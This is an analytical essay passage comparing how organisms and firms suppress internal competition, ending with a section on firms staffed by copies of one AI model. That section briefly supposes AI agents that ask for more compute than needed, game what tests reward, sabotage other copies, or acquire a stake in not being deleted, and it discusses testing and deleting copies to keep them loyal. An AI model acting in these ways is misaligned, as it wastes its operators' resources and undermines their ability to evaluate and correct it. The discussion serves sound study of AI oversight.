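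Jackall describes how a boss could get what he wanted without knowing too much about it, including what harm it would do. The boss would ask a subordinate for his best thinking on a problem, then keep telling him he could surely do better until the subordinate had worked out every detail of the solution the boss had in mind from the start.

Failures were equally hard to attribute to anyone. After a new process failed at a cost of nearly $50 million, the researchers who had developed it blamed the engineers for carrying it out badly, and the engineers blamed the researchers for a bad idea. If a firm can't tell which group is right, it can't use the failure to decide whom to promote.

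In *Mazes Sequence Summary*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz builds on Jackall's book to make a much stronger claim, that middle managers must give up all their other goals and values and put everything they have into manipulating the system. He argues that because too many qualified people compete for too few posts, a manager who also cares about the product, or about getting home for dinner, loses to one who doesn't.

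Even a small advantage of this kind would matter in a tall hierarchy. Suppose half of all junior managers put promotion first, and this raises the odds in their favour by 20% at each step. After five promotions, they hold 71% of the posts, and after twenty they hold 97%. This assumes that their priorities and the size of their advantage stay the same at every level. If people who reach the top relax and start to care about the product, much of the effect disappears.

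The other studies support parts of this argument. Firms promoted salespeople partly for outselling their teammates, and those who tended to work alone rose faster. But people were promoted largely for real sales, which can't be dismissed as manipulating the system. Many of the telephone fundraisers did not cheat more even when it seemed safer, so not everyone drops their other values when they would gain from it. However, these employees had not been selected through a dozen rounds of promotion. About half the financial advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs.

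Mowshowitz could reply that in all these jobs output or misconduct leaves a record, whereas his claim is about managers whose work doesn't. That seems reasonable, but it suggests a different explanation from his. A manager's results depend heavily on luck and on the people under him, so his bosses may judge him on loyalty and appearances instead, however many candidates there are. One could compare firms where competition for posts is equally fierce but managers' results are easier to measure in some than in others. If competition is the cause, self-serving conduct should be equally common in all of them.

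Pay may make a difference too. Ashraf and Bandiera (2018) review evidence from inside organisations and report that some bosses favour their own group in ways that harm the organisation, and that financial incentives can reduce this bias. Bosses who respond to such incentives still care about things other than office politics.

Jackall also asked a different question from Mowshowitz. In *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009), which draws on fieldwork in 13 large organisations, he says he wanted to know how bureaucracy shapes moral consciousness. His question is about how organisations change the people in them, whereas Mowshowitz's argument is largely about which people get promoted. Interviews with existing managers can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require a study that recorded what new managers cared about before their first promotion, then followed both those who rose and those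 who didn't.

### Which reading each finding favours

| Finding | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| Some fundraisers invented more pledges when checks seemed to weaken | Incentives |
| Other fundraisers under the same checks did not respond | Selection, if the difference lasts |
| Advisers with a record were far likelier to offend again | Selection, though many firms dismiss offenders |
| Advisers offended more after a merger brought in colleagues with a record | Selection through imitation, unless they were learning about the risks |
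| Firms promoted top sellers, who managed worse | Selection for selling ability, under a rule that firms may have chosen for its incentives |
| Employees helped less where promotion paid more | Incentives, weakly |
| Enron's staff traded ratings and undermined colleagues | Incentives, with rapid turnover as a second possible cause |
| Fruit pickers sped up when the pay scheme changed | Incentives, strongly |
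| Jackall's managers put the boss's wishes first | Either |

The best evidence that conduct persists concerns financial advisers who cheat clients, while the best evidence that firms promote on the wrong trait concerns sales staff and their skill at selling. Because cheating and sales skill are different traits, the two findings can't be combined to show that selection makes firms more self-serving. To show that, researchers would have to find that the same selfish habit helps employees get promoted and persists after their promotion, all within the same firm.

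## How organisms and firms hold internal competition down

Self-serving behaviour harms a firm less if something restrains it, as a body's defences restrain most cheating cells. Biologists know a good deal about how bodies and insect colonies suppress competition among their members, but they disagree about how much a group must suppress it to count as an adapted unit.

### Starting from a single cell

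Most familiar animals begin as one fertilised egg, so their cells are genetically identical apart from new mutations. A cell that gives up its own reproduction therefore helps copies of its own genes. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multicellularity in animals* that starting from a single cell also works against cheating cells. When an animal reproduces by splitting in two, each half may contain some cheating cells, which continue to live off the rest. But if it reproduces through single cells, a cheating cell produces a body made entirely of cheats, which competes poorly with other bodies.

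Many animals also set aside their reproductive cells early. The roundworm *C. elegans* does so after four rounds of cell division, and if an experimenter removes those cells, the worm develops normally but never has eggs or sperm. A cheating cell elsewhere in the worm's body therefore leaves no descendants after the worm dies, and the same is true of most tumours in other animals.

Competition can continue among the reproductive cells. In men, the stem cells that produce sperm keep dividing, and those with mutations that make them divide faster become a growing share of the total. Some of these mutations cause developmental disorders in children, which is why those disorders become more common with the father's age faster than the mutation rate alone would predict.

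Many animals thrive without either device. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, buds off a new individual every few days and keeps stem cells that can turn into body or reproductive tissue. For decades, laboratories have kept flatworm strains that reproduce only by splitting, and these seem to function as well as sexual strains. Howe and colleagues conclude that selection among cells is possible in most kinds of animal, though open conflict appears rare. Few researchers have looked for such conflict in animals like *Hydra*, so it may be more common than it seems.

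A company that spins off a division of 2,000 people reproduces more like *Hydra* than like a roundworm, because any cheats in the division go with it. *Hydra*'s success suggests that this needn't be fatal. But complex bodies have evolved only from cells that stayed together after dividing, never from separate cells that gathered. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* forms groups by gathering, and their average relatedness is 0.98. (Relatedness is roughly the chance that two individuals share a gene by descent, which is 1 for clones and 0.5 for full siblings.) Even so, some strains put more than their share of cells into spores and leave others to form the sterile stalk. Firms also form by gathering, and the people they recruit are mostly strangers to one another.

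### Policing

Bodies and colonies also act against cheats directly. Tumour suppressor genes check cell division, the body confines stem cells to particular sites, and the immune system attacks some abnormal cells. Howe and colleagues compare this with a honey bee hive, where workers remove eggs that other workers laid. Such defences take energy that an animal could use to grow or fight infection, so selection does not perfect them. Similarly, the owner in Jensen and Meckling's model stops paying for audits once another dollar of auditing saves less than a dollar.

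The bees' policing does not depend on any benefit to the hive. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons as 1/2, and to other workers' sons as

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. If she mated once, the second figure is 0.75, and a worker's genes do better if she leaves her sisters' eggs alone. If she mated with ten males, it is 0.30, and they do better if she removes those eggs in favour of the queen's. Honey bee queens mate many times, and few of the males in their hives are workers' sons.

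How much conflict there is to suppress depends on how a group began and how large it has grown. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that the first multicellular bodies had none, because they consisted of a few cloned cells that had hardly had time to mutate, and that conflict arose as bodies grew. Insect colonies began as families, and he thinks conflict mattered in them from the start. A worker who replaced the queen would raise sons and daughters instead of brothers and sisters, and she is equally related to both. The old queen and the other workers would lose, because the queen would get grandchildren instead of offspring and the workers would get nieces and nephews instead of siblings.

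The biologist Jacobus Boomsma disagrees. He argues that permanent worker castes arose only in families already closed to outside mates, where no worker could have taken over in this way. Bourke doubts the evidence for this is strong enough.

As a colony grows, its workers compete less over succession, because each has a smaller chance of becoming queen. Growth may increase competition within a firm, because a growing firm adds management posts, whereas a large colony can still have a single queen. Jensen gave these added posts as one reason middle managers want growth.

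### Frank's model

Frank has a simple model of how relatedness and policing combine. Members of a group share a resource. Let $z$ be how hard one member tries to take more than its share, $\bar z$ the average of this in its group, and $a$ the proportion of the resource that policing protects. Leaving out the costs of policing and of grabbing, a member's fitness is

$$w = \left[a + (1-a)\frac{z}{\bar z}\right]\left[1 - (1-a)\bar z\right]$$

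The first bracket is the member's share of the resource. Members divide the protected part equally and compete for the rest. The second bracket is the group's success, which falls as more selfishness escapes policing.

Suppose there is no policing ($a = 0$) and everyone is equally selfish. A member that becomes slightly more selfish gains at the rate $(1-z)/z$ by taking a larger share. But its relatives in the group tend to have the same trait, so the group's average rises too, by an amount that depends on relatedness, $r$. That costs the member $r/z$. Selfishness settles where the gain equals the cost, at

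$$z^* = 1 - r$$

and the group's success is then equal to $r$. If policing is held fixed at $a$, the same reasoning gives

$$z^* = \frac{1-r}{1-a(1-r)}, \qquad \text{group success} = \frac{r}{1-a(1-r)}$$

| Relatedness | Selfishness, no policing | Success, no policing | Selfishness, 90% policing | Success, 90% policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
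| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Clones need no policing. Frank counts each individual as a member of its own group, so a group of ten unrelated individuals has a relatedness of 0.1, and relatedness is zero only if the group is infinitely large. Holmström's ten partners, who each received a tenth of the output, were in a similar position to those ten individuals.

Policing helps strangers a great deal, but it has to be nearly complete. Ten strangers who protect 90% of the resource achieve about half of what clones achieve, and protecting 99% raises that to 92%. They also try five times as hard to cheat as they would without policing, because they have to get past it. If the policing stopped, this selfishness would destroy the group, so Frank compares it to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until the fish is brought to the surface. When cheating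 also harms the cheater, however, strong policing can reduce selfishness, because most of the effort would be wasted.

A firm that has long relied on tight controls may have staff who are practised at getting round them, so it could do worse after dropping the controls than if it had never had them. But employees can change their habits faster than a species can evolve, so the damage might not last.

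Policing has to spread before it can help. In Frank's model, it does so from a low level if

$$r < 1 - c$$

where $c$ is the cost to an individual of policing. If $c$ is 0.2, policing spreads in groups with a relatedness below 0.8. Closer relatives already restrain themselves, so policing would gain them too little to cover its cost. Frank also found that if some members are even slightly stronger than others, they take over most of the policing, because it uses up a smaller part of their resources. Firms, too, leave most monitoring to the people with the most power, although they do so by appointment.

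### When a group counts as adapted

Gardner and Grafen's *Capturing the superorganism* (2009) sets a strict test for describing a group as if its goal were to maximise its own reproductive success. The description must correctly predict how natural selection changes gene frequencies. A group is optimal if no possible alternative would give it greater reproductive success, and the description is fully justified if six links hold between selection and optimality.

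| Link | Clonal groups | Competition fully repressed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If all groups are optimal, selection changes no gene's frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. If all groups are optimal, no rare new variant can spread | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. If all groups fall equally short, selection changes no gene's frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. If all groups fall equally short, some rare new variant can spread | Yes | No | No |
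| 5. If groups differ, each gene's change in frequency equals its covariance with group success | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. If no gene is changing and no new variant can spread, all groups are optimal | Yes | No | No |

Gardner and Grafen use "full repression" to mean that all members of a group have the same expected reproductive success, whatever their genes. Clonality reduces the within-group term of the Price partition to zero by removing genetic differences between members, and full repression does so by preventing those differences from giving any member an advantage. Where neither condition holds, a selfish variant may spread within groups that were all optimal to begin with, so group success alone is not enough to predict the outcome.

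Link 4 fails under repression because a better group may need several new kinds of member at once. Suppose a colony would do best with some members that dig and others that guard, but neither kind exists yet. In a clonal colony, one new genotype that can produce both is enough, because every member carries it. Where members differ genetically, a rare digger and a rare guard will seldom end up in the same colony, and neither may be much use without the other. Groups can therefore get stuck below their best, so link 6 fails too.

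Gardner and Grafen concede that no real species eliminates selection within groups, but they accept that a group can count as adapted if such selection is negligible, as in honey bee colonies, where policing represses almost all competition. They deny that policing is itself a group adaptation, because on their account group adaptation begins only after something has removed competition within the group. Whatever removed it must therefore have evolved for another reason, such as the relatedness of worker bees to the queen's sons.

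Their model treats all members as interchangeable, which leaves out the division between queens and workers. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extend it to colonies with one queen and sterile workers, and find that all six links hold. Workers can differ from one another to any degree, because only the queen reproduces. If the workers' genes affect how the colony functions, the queen must be at least slightly related to them, or a useful gene in the workers may never reach the next generation. A second queen, or workers that lay eggs, would break all six links. Few species, among them some stingless bees and some ants, have colonies with one queen and sterile workers.

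Twyman and Gardner also suggest that link 4 could hold for repressed groups if an improved group arrived fully formed, for example by migrating from elsewhere. This is rare in nature but common in business, where a founder can hire the diggers and the guards on the same day.

### Disputes over the test

The philosopher Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who also applied multilevel selection to business, think the test is too strict. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011), they point out that altruism can spread to almost everyone despite some selection against it within groups. They would then call it a group adaptation, because selection among groups made it common. Gardner and Grafen accept negligible selection within groups, which narrows the disagreement, but the two sides still differ over cases where selection within groups is substantial and selection among groups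 is stronger.

Sober and Wilson mainly object that Gardner and Grafen are inconsistent. Gardner and Grafen always treat individuals as adapted, even when all the selection has been among groups, because they measure an individual's success partly by its effect on relatives. Sober and Wilson reply that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. They also think policing can be a group adaptation. Punishing a cheat may harm the punisher but benefit everyone else, and groups whose members did this could have outcompeted other groups long before any group was well adapted as a whole. This is a sound answer to the claim that policing cannot be a group adaptation, though it doesn't show that the bees' policing arose that way.

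If Sober and Wilson are right, a firm's audit system could be a firm-level adaptation even if employees still compete. To count as one, audit systems would have to be common because firms that had them outlasted or outgrew the rest. That is hard to assume, because Dosi and colleagues measured only weak market selection.

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, ask whether clonality or repression makes the better case for group adaptation. They set aside the problem with link 4, because a similar one can arise for individuals. Their answer depends on which genetic differences count. If only existing differences count, clonal groups satisfy the remaining links, while repressed groups can fail link 5. If any possible difference counts, the links hold if and only if all members of a group have equal success. A clonal group whose members had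 unequal success would fail, because a gene that happened to occur only in the luckier members would spread.

If everyone in an office is honest but padding a budget would benefit whoever did it, the office is safe only until it hires someone who pads. If padding brings no advantage, a dishonest recruit gains nothing from it and colleagues have no reason to copy him.

Okasha and Paternotte add that a group can pass the test for the wrong reason. Cloned aphids that live in a cluster but ignore one another may have equal success simply because they are equally healthy. The proposed check is to imagine that some members had different genes and ask whether their own success would change. If it would, nothing in the group was keeping success equal. A hundred equally skilled taxi drivers who rent cars from one owner and keep their fares would fail this check, because a driver who learned a faster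 route would earn more than the others.

### Firms' controls compared

| Firm's control | Nearest biological device | What it does to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Worker bees removing eggs | Punishes it when caught |
| Dismissal | Immune attack on abnormal cells | Punishes it and removes variation |
| Flat pay | Equal chances for paired chromosomes | Removes the payoff in pay |
| Profit sharing | Relatedness | Makes the cheat bear a little of the harm |
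| Promotion by seniority or lot | Random transmission of symbionts | Removes the payoff in promotion |
| Shared identity | Relatedness | Reduces variation in what people want |

Monitoring removes the benefit of cheating only if nearly all cheating is caught, as Frank's example of the ten strangers shows. Monitoring can also make people less willing to work. In *The Problems and Promise of Hierarchy*, Freeland and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) argue that control from above tends to alienate employees, which matters most in jobs that need initiative. Frank mentions that bees prevented from laying eggs may instead work more for the colony, though nobody had shown this when he wrote.

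Freeland and Zuckerman Sivan trace a firm's power over its staff to its right to hire and fire. Courts usually support an employer who dismisses someone for disobeying a reasonable order. But managers often need colleagues to tell them who is cheating, and another of Frank's models suggests when colleagues will bother. Members of a group can expel selfish members after a first period together, and those who remain benefit in a second. Expulsion spreads if its cost $c$ satisfies

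$$c < \frac{K(d-r)}{1-d}$$

where $d$ is the cost of cooperating and $K$ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. With ten strangers ($r = 0.1$) and $d = 0.5$, expulsion is worth a cost of up to 0.8 if the periods matter equally, but only 0.08 if the second matters a tenth as much. Someone on a six-week project has little reason to report a shirker.

Dismissal is less final than the immune system's destruction of a cell, because another firm may hire the offender, as often happened with the financial advisers.

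Flat pay resembles the way animals form eggs and sperm. Chromosomes come in pairs, and each member of a pair normally has an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm. Neither can spread at the other's expense, so a chromosome leaves more copies only if the animal has more offspring. An employee on a flat salary can't raise her pay by outdoing a colleague either, but she also earns no more when the firm does well. Economists justify flat pay by arguing that it sacrifices some effort to align employees better with the firm's aims, but Freeland and Zuckerman Sivan find no evidence that the better alignment outweighs the lost effort.

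Profit sharing gives employees a stake in the whole firm, but in a large firm the stake is tiny. If 1,000 employees divide a tenth of the profits equally, someone whose shirking costs the firm $1,000 loses 10 cents. In a firm of five he would lose $20, but even that is unlikely to stop him if nobody is watching.

Many animals carry symbionts, such as helpful bacteria that live inside them, and these may harm their host as they compete to reach new hosts. Frank explains that a host can make this competition pointless by randomizing which symbionts succeed. Selection does not readily produce this arrangement, because the host benefits only after the symbionts have evolved to compete less. A firm can foresee the benefit and deliberately make competition for promotion pointless, by promoting people strictly by seniority or by lot. It can then no longer choose the best managers, and it loses the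 effort that people make to win promotion.

A firm that recruits all its future managers from a graduate scheme is closer to an organism that sets aside its reproductive cells. Shop-floor workers never become managers, so they can't carry self-serving habits into management. The graduates still compete with one another, like the stem cells that produce sperm, and the most self-serving among them may win.

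Competition for posts can occur without a conflict of interest. Howe and colleagues describe embryos in which stronger cells replace weaker ones, and because the cells are clones, the losers' genes do as well as the winners'. A contest for promotion would be like this if every candidate cared only that the firm got the best manager.

Shared identity could bring people closer to that attitude. Freeland and Zuckerman Sivan think firms have an advantage in building it because those at the top control who may speak for the firm, so they can present a consistent picture of what it stands for and make believable promises about fair procedures. But they keep the legal right to take back any authority they delegate, and most firms never win this kind of loyalty. The argument is theoretical and does not show how much identification reduces self-serving conduct. Workers can also be loyal to each other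 rather than to the firm, as the fruit pickers were when they held back effort to protect one another's pay.

### What a human firm could manage

No human firm can have a clonal staff, though a firm staffed by copies of a single AI model might start with something close to it. A firm also can't fully repress internal competition, because it doesn't control everything its employees value. Even with equal pay and promotion by lot, they could still gain by putting in less effort, winning the admiration of colleagues or impressing another employer.

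A firm can come much closer to eliminating internal competition over one kind of conduct than over all conduct at once. If it books and pays for all travel itself, even a dishonest employee cannot profit from inflated travel claims. Bourke's view of adaptation gives some support to judging firms one kind of conduct at a time. He argues that complex adaptations can appear wherever members' interests coincide over a particular trait, even if they conflict over others. Naked mole-rat workers have not permanently lost the ability to breed, so their colonies fall short of the strictest definitions of a superorganism, but they still build elaborate tunnel systems and recruit one another to food.

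A fast-food chain may be the closest equivalent to Twyman and Gardner's single-queen colony. If head office writes the manual and new restaurants copy only the manual, a crew's bad habits disappear when its restaurant closes. A manager who takes his habits to another restaurant has the same effect as a worker that lays eggs. A crew's good ideas also disappear when its restaurant closes unless head office has added them to the manual, much as a useful gene in sterile workers is lost unless the queen also carries it.

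## The view that AI staff would make firms organism-like

A restaurant chain can copy its manual exactly, but it has to hire new people to follow it. If the workers were software, the chain could copy them too. A clonal staff is a workforce of copies of one AI model that start with the same dispositions. Some writers think such a staff would have so little internal conflict that the firm would work much like a body.

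### Save, copy, delete

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made the argument about emulations, hypothetical programs that would imitate particular people's brains closely enough to do those people's jobs. An emulation would get tired and bored, as the person it imitates does. A firm could save its state when it was working at its best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. If a job needed preparation, such as reading a long case file, the firm could have one copy prepare, save it, and make the working copies from it. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

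The same procedure could produce loyal staff. The firm would put copies of a saved state through psychological tests and staged situations and inspect their software until it understood their loyalties. Every later copy of that state would start with the same motives. Experience might change those motives, so the firm would delete each copy after a limited time and replace it with a fresh one.

All this requires emulations that accept deletion, which most people would try to escape. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expects some people to be suitable. Some believe they survive if an identical copy carries on, and more than a third of philosophers in one survey leaned toward that view in a similar case. Others, like some soldiers, care more about a cause than about their own survival.

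Deleting copies protects such a firm in roughly the way that starting from a single egg protects an animal. A copy that turns selfish can harm the job it is working on, but it leaves no successors unless the firm saves it.

### Why such groups would spread

Shulman gives three reasons why superorganisms would displace emulations that looked after their own interests. The first is competition in the labour market. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs, someone can profit by making another copy, so copying continues until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. Suppose that cost is $1 an hour and an ordinary emulation earns exactly that. A superorganism whose members produce 20% more can pay up to $1.20 an hour for hardware. As it bids for hardware to run more copies, the rent rises above $1 and the ordinary emulations can't pay it.

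He also expects superorganisms to profit from their improvements. An improved emulation that copied itself freely would soon drive down the price of its own work. Members of a superorganism could hold back from copying themselves without needing patents or courts to stop them, and the profits could pay for more experiments. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them, and then drop the ban.

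Much of the procedure carries over to today's AI models. A model is a file, so a firm with access to it can start any number of copies from the same state. The firm can also end an AI agent's session without asking the agent, so it needs no theory of personal identity unless the model has acquired some stake in continuing.

Testing carries over less well. One round of tests covers every copy of a model, whereas a firm that hires a thousand people has to interview them all. But Hadfield and Koh explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that a model's goals are opaque even to its developers. They compare specifying an AI agent's rewards to writing a contract, which always leaves some cases out, and conclude that we can't be sure what the agent is optimising for.

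The market argument changes more, because most firms rent their AI from a developer who will rent the same model to their rivals, so the advantage of a staff of identical copies may not last. The developer controls copying by keeping the model's file private, so the model's own restraint isn't needed. Some developers, however, publish their files for anyone to copy.

### When all the staff are alike

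Suppose a firm starts extra copies of whichever AI agents report the best results. Among human managers, a rule like that would spread whatever conduct produces good reports. If the agents are identical, the firm only gets more of what it already had. The within-firm term of the Price partition for firm $j$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_k(w_{jk}, z_{jk}) = \mathrm{E}_k\big[w_{jk}\,(z_{jk} - Z_j)\big]$$

If all the staff are alike, each one's trait $z_{jk}$ equals the firm's average $Z_j$. Every bracket is then zero, so the whole term is zero whatever the payoffs $w_{jk}$. Clonal groups of animals pass Gardner and Grafen's test of group adaptation for the same reason.

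Murray's payoffs show how much this can matter in a hypothetical case of four firms with twenty workers each. At first, 60 of the 80 workers cooperate and 20 defect. Each kind of conduct then spreads, and each firm grows, in proportion to what it earns.

| | Every firm has 15 cooperators and 5 defectors | Three firms have only cooperators, one has only defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 75% | 75% |
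| Between-firm term | 0 | +0.107 |
| Within-firm term | −0.107 | 0 |
| Cooperators after | 64% | 86% |

The four firms together earn 700 whether each one mixes cooperators and defectors or employs only one type. In mixed firms, defectors do better than their cooperative colleagues, and all four firms do equally well. In uniform firms, defectors have no cooperative colleagues to exploit, and their firm grows more slowly than the rest.

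Staff can be dishonest even when the within-firm term is zero. The term is zero for the twenty defectors in the fourth firm because they are all alike, yet they earn half of what twenty cooperators would. The argument rules out only selection within the firm, and a firm can come to have self-serving staff in other ways.

It also applies only while the copies stay alike. AI agents that start the same may receive different instructions, read different files and keep different notes. Suppose one agent in a hundred picks up the habit of asking for more computing time than it needs, and the firm makes 50% more copies of each such agent than of each of the others. The habit reaches about 1.5% of the staff after one round of copying, and more than half after twelve. Going back to the original saved state each time, as Shulman proposed, would keep the habit from accumulating, but a firm that saves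 its most successful agents, habits included, loses that protection.

### Less conflict and better copying

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company of this kind in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). Copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and plan every product, review every code change and conduct every negotiation. Patel is writing about future AI that can do almost anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

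He makes two separate claims. The first is that such a firm has no principal-agent problem among its staff, because no employee pursues anything other than the firm's profit, though he thinks the problem gets worse between the firm and its shareholders. This answers the objection that a firm contains too much conflict to resemble a body. The second claim, which he takes from Branwen, is that AI firms can copy themselves, including whole teams whose members work well together. Branwen thought human firms could not evolve much because they are made of people. This second claim answers the objection that firms inherit too little to adapt by selection.

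Either claim could be true without the other. A firm might run two AI models that compete for the same budget and sabotage each other's projects, and an exact copy of that firm would have the same rivalry. Another firm might have staff who work well together but depend so heavily on one city's customers that no copy of it could succeed elsewhere.

The second claim could greatly change the figures in Yudkowsky's argument. If each offshoot keeps 99.9% of what distinguished its parent, instead of 70%, more than 90% is left after a hundred generations. And if a generation lasts a month instead of twenty years, a small advantage that took more than 15,000 years to spread would take 64 years. But a month may be too short for better firms to outperform others in the market, so firms could copy themselves faster than selection could reliably favor the better ones.

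Copying a firm's staff also doesn't copy the whole firm. A second copy of a profitable shop has to compete with the first for customers, and it doesn't automatically get a lease, a licence or a reputation. Patel partly accepts this. When labour is cheap to copy, he expects a firm's advantage to come from its private data and knowledge of its industry, which rivals will struggle to get. But a firm can give those to its own offshoots, so his argument for better heredity largely holds.

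### Which limits on size come from private interests

If a staff without private interests works so much better, firms might grow far larger. Hadfield and Koh survey the reasons economists have given for why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. Some concern incentives, such as the cost of monitoring people who would rather not work. Hadfield and Koh suggest that developers could design an AI agent's rewards so that it has no incentive to shirk. Other reasons concern communication, such as the difficulty of putting what one knows into words.

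*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives three reasons why human organisations work less well as they grow, and only one of them involves a private interest.

| Limit | Private interest? | What copies of one AI model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and memory are finite | No | The firm can add copies, but they still have to coordinate |
| People can't put all their knowledge into words | No | One copy can hand another its complete working state |
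| People have careers of their own to think about | Yes | The limit disappears if AI agents have no such concerns |

Their illustrative model gives some idea of what removing one limit would do. A worker's coordination score $y_*$ measures how well output holds up as colleagues are added, whether through better communication or better-aligned incentives. As long as the firm's average score is below 1, output per worker peaks when the number of workers is

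$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1 - y_*} - 1$$

Most of the humans in the model score 0.75, which makes the best firm size six. If private interests cause half of the shortfall from 1, a share chosen only for illustration, removing them raises the score to 0.875 and the best size to thirteen. If they cause all of it, removing them raises the score to 1. A larger firm then always produces more per worker, and only demand limits its growth.

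The formula doesn't include skill at the work. Imas and colleagues find that AI that coordinates only as well as an average human works best in firms of about seven copies, even when it is better than every human at the tasks. *The Headless Firm* (2026) describes an older model, by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which some control is lost at each layer of management. If each layer passes on 90% of the control it receives, 53% remains after six layers. If each passes on 99%, 94% remains. AI might reduce that loss by reporting accurately and without delay, whether or not the staff at the bottom have private interests.

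### The cost of sameness

A firm can't learn by trial among its staff if they all work the same way. If a hundred salespeople each have an independent 5% chance of finding a better way to sell, at least one of them almost certainly will, and the others can copy her. If a hundred AI agents all approach the job in the same way, the chance that any of them finds a better way is still 5%.

A firm staffed by AI agents can, however, create variation on purpose. Shulman proposed training thousands or even millions of copies in different ways, using the best as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. This brings selection back inside the firm, with the firm as the breeder. It carries the same risk as breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs. If some copies score well by spoiling the work of others, or by learning what the test rewards, the firm will fill its next workforce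 with them.

Identical AI agents share faults as well as strengths. If each of a hundred employees has an independent 1% chance of approving a certain type of fraudulent invoice, on average one of them will approve it. With a hundred identical AI agents the average is also one, but there is a 99% chance that none will approve it and a 1% chance that all of them will, which could ruin a firm that can easily absorb the loss from one bad invoice.

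Hadfield and Koh worry about the same problem across the economy, since many firms may use the same model and their mistakes won't cancel out. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when the stock market lost about $1 trillion in value in fifteen minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. If every firm used the same model, selection between firms would also weaken, because no firm would have better staff for the market to favour.

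Copies also share weak spots. In the model of Imas and colleagues, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Output depends on the harmonic mean of the team's average coding and writing scores, which penalises weakness in either. A coder or a writer alone rates 1.8, but an equal mix of the two rates 5. An AI model that scored 3 at both would outdo either one alone, but any number of its copies would still rate 3. A firm could avoid this by combining several specialised models, but its staff would then no longer be clonal.

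### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted much of Shulman's argument. He observed that small units share values more closely than large ones, in both species and human organisations. A single animal's brain does so more than its family or species, and a team or firm more than a nation. One of his objections is that shared values don't ensure coordination, because two people who want exactly the same thing can still get in each other's way.

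The best answer to Hanson is that copies share more than values, since they have learned the same things in the same way and one can pass another everything it is working on. But the evidence so far favours Hanson. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks because the agents lost information in handovers, worked at cross purposes or failed to check results. In other tests, adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to cooperation between agents, and OpenAI researchers find that agents trained as a team easily fall back on working separately.

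Queller and Strassmann measure cooperation and conflict on separate scales. These failures lower a firm's cooperation but don't necessarily raise its conflict, so a firm staffed by identical agents could have very little conflict and still cooperate too poorly to be much like an organism. Developers may be able to train agents to coordinate better, but training could not make a human staff identical.

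Hanson also argued that copies assigned to different tasks will diverge, and that what they learn may be hard to merge into a single mind. Suppose fifty AI agents each spend a month learning a different client's accounts. The firm can delete them and lose what they learned, or save them all and have fifty different workers, whose values may have diverged along with their knowledge. A single version good enough for all fifty clients may serve each client worse than its specialist would. Hanson expected a firm that allowed only short-lived copies of one central mind to innovate much less.

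Patel's essay answers this by proposing that a central model could keep learning from its copies through written summaries, direct exchange of internal representations, or precise changes to its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It would then send out new copies that know what all the old ones knew. Written summaries already work for people, since a departing accountant can leave good notes. The rest is a forecast about future AI, and learning from fifty specialists without picking up any of their bad habits may be harder than learning the facts they found. Hanson's objection seems strongest here, because the more a firm benefits from letting its AI agents specialise, the less clonal its staff becomes.

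His third objection is that property rights, contracts and trade already secure most of the gains Shulman hoped for. Farmers who use their land well have long displaced those who use it badly, without belonging to a superorganism. Emulations could even agree to the terms of their lives before they were created, including termination when they could no longer pay for their hardware. A society would need property rights anyway to protect each group of copies from the others, and Hanson thinks extending them to dealings within a group would cost little.

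But contracts do leave gaps. In the example of paying for effort, the best bonus secured only half the surplus that would be possible if the firm could see effort directly. Hadfield and Koh note that people fill the gaps in contracts with shared norms and informal promises. A staff that wanted the same things as the firm would be most useful in filling these gaps. But Hadfield and Koh also regard an AI agent's rewards as a kind of incomplete contract. A firm that replaces employees with AI agents may therefore exchange gaps in its contracts for gaps in its instructions, and it is not obvious which would cost the firm more.

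Hanson mainly disputed that superorganisms would grow to the size of a civilisation. In a note added to his reply, he accepts that all the workers in some range of jobs may be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would coordinate a bit better as a result. That range could easily cover a firm's accounts department. So his disagreement with Shulman about firms is mostly over how much better the copies would coordinate.

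### How much of the work AI agents already do

The fullest figures come from the AI developer Anthropic, which estimates that its main model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from almost none in February. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Including work done jointly with people, Claude took part in about 90%. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers credited much of the speedup to AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

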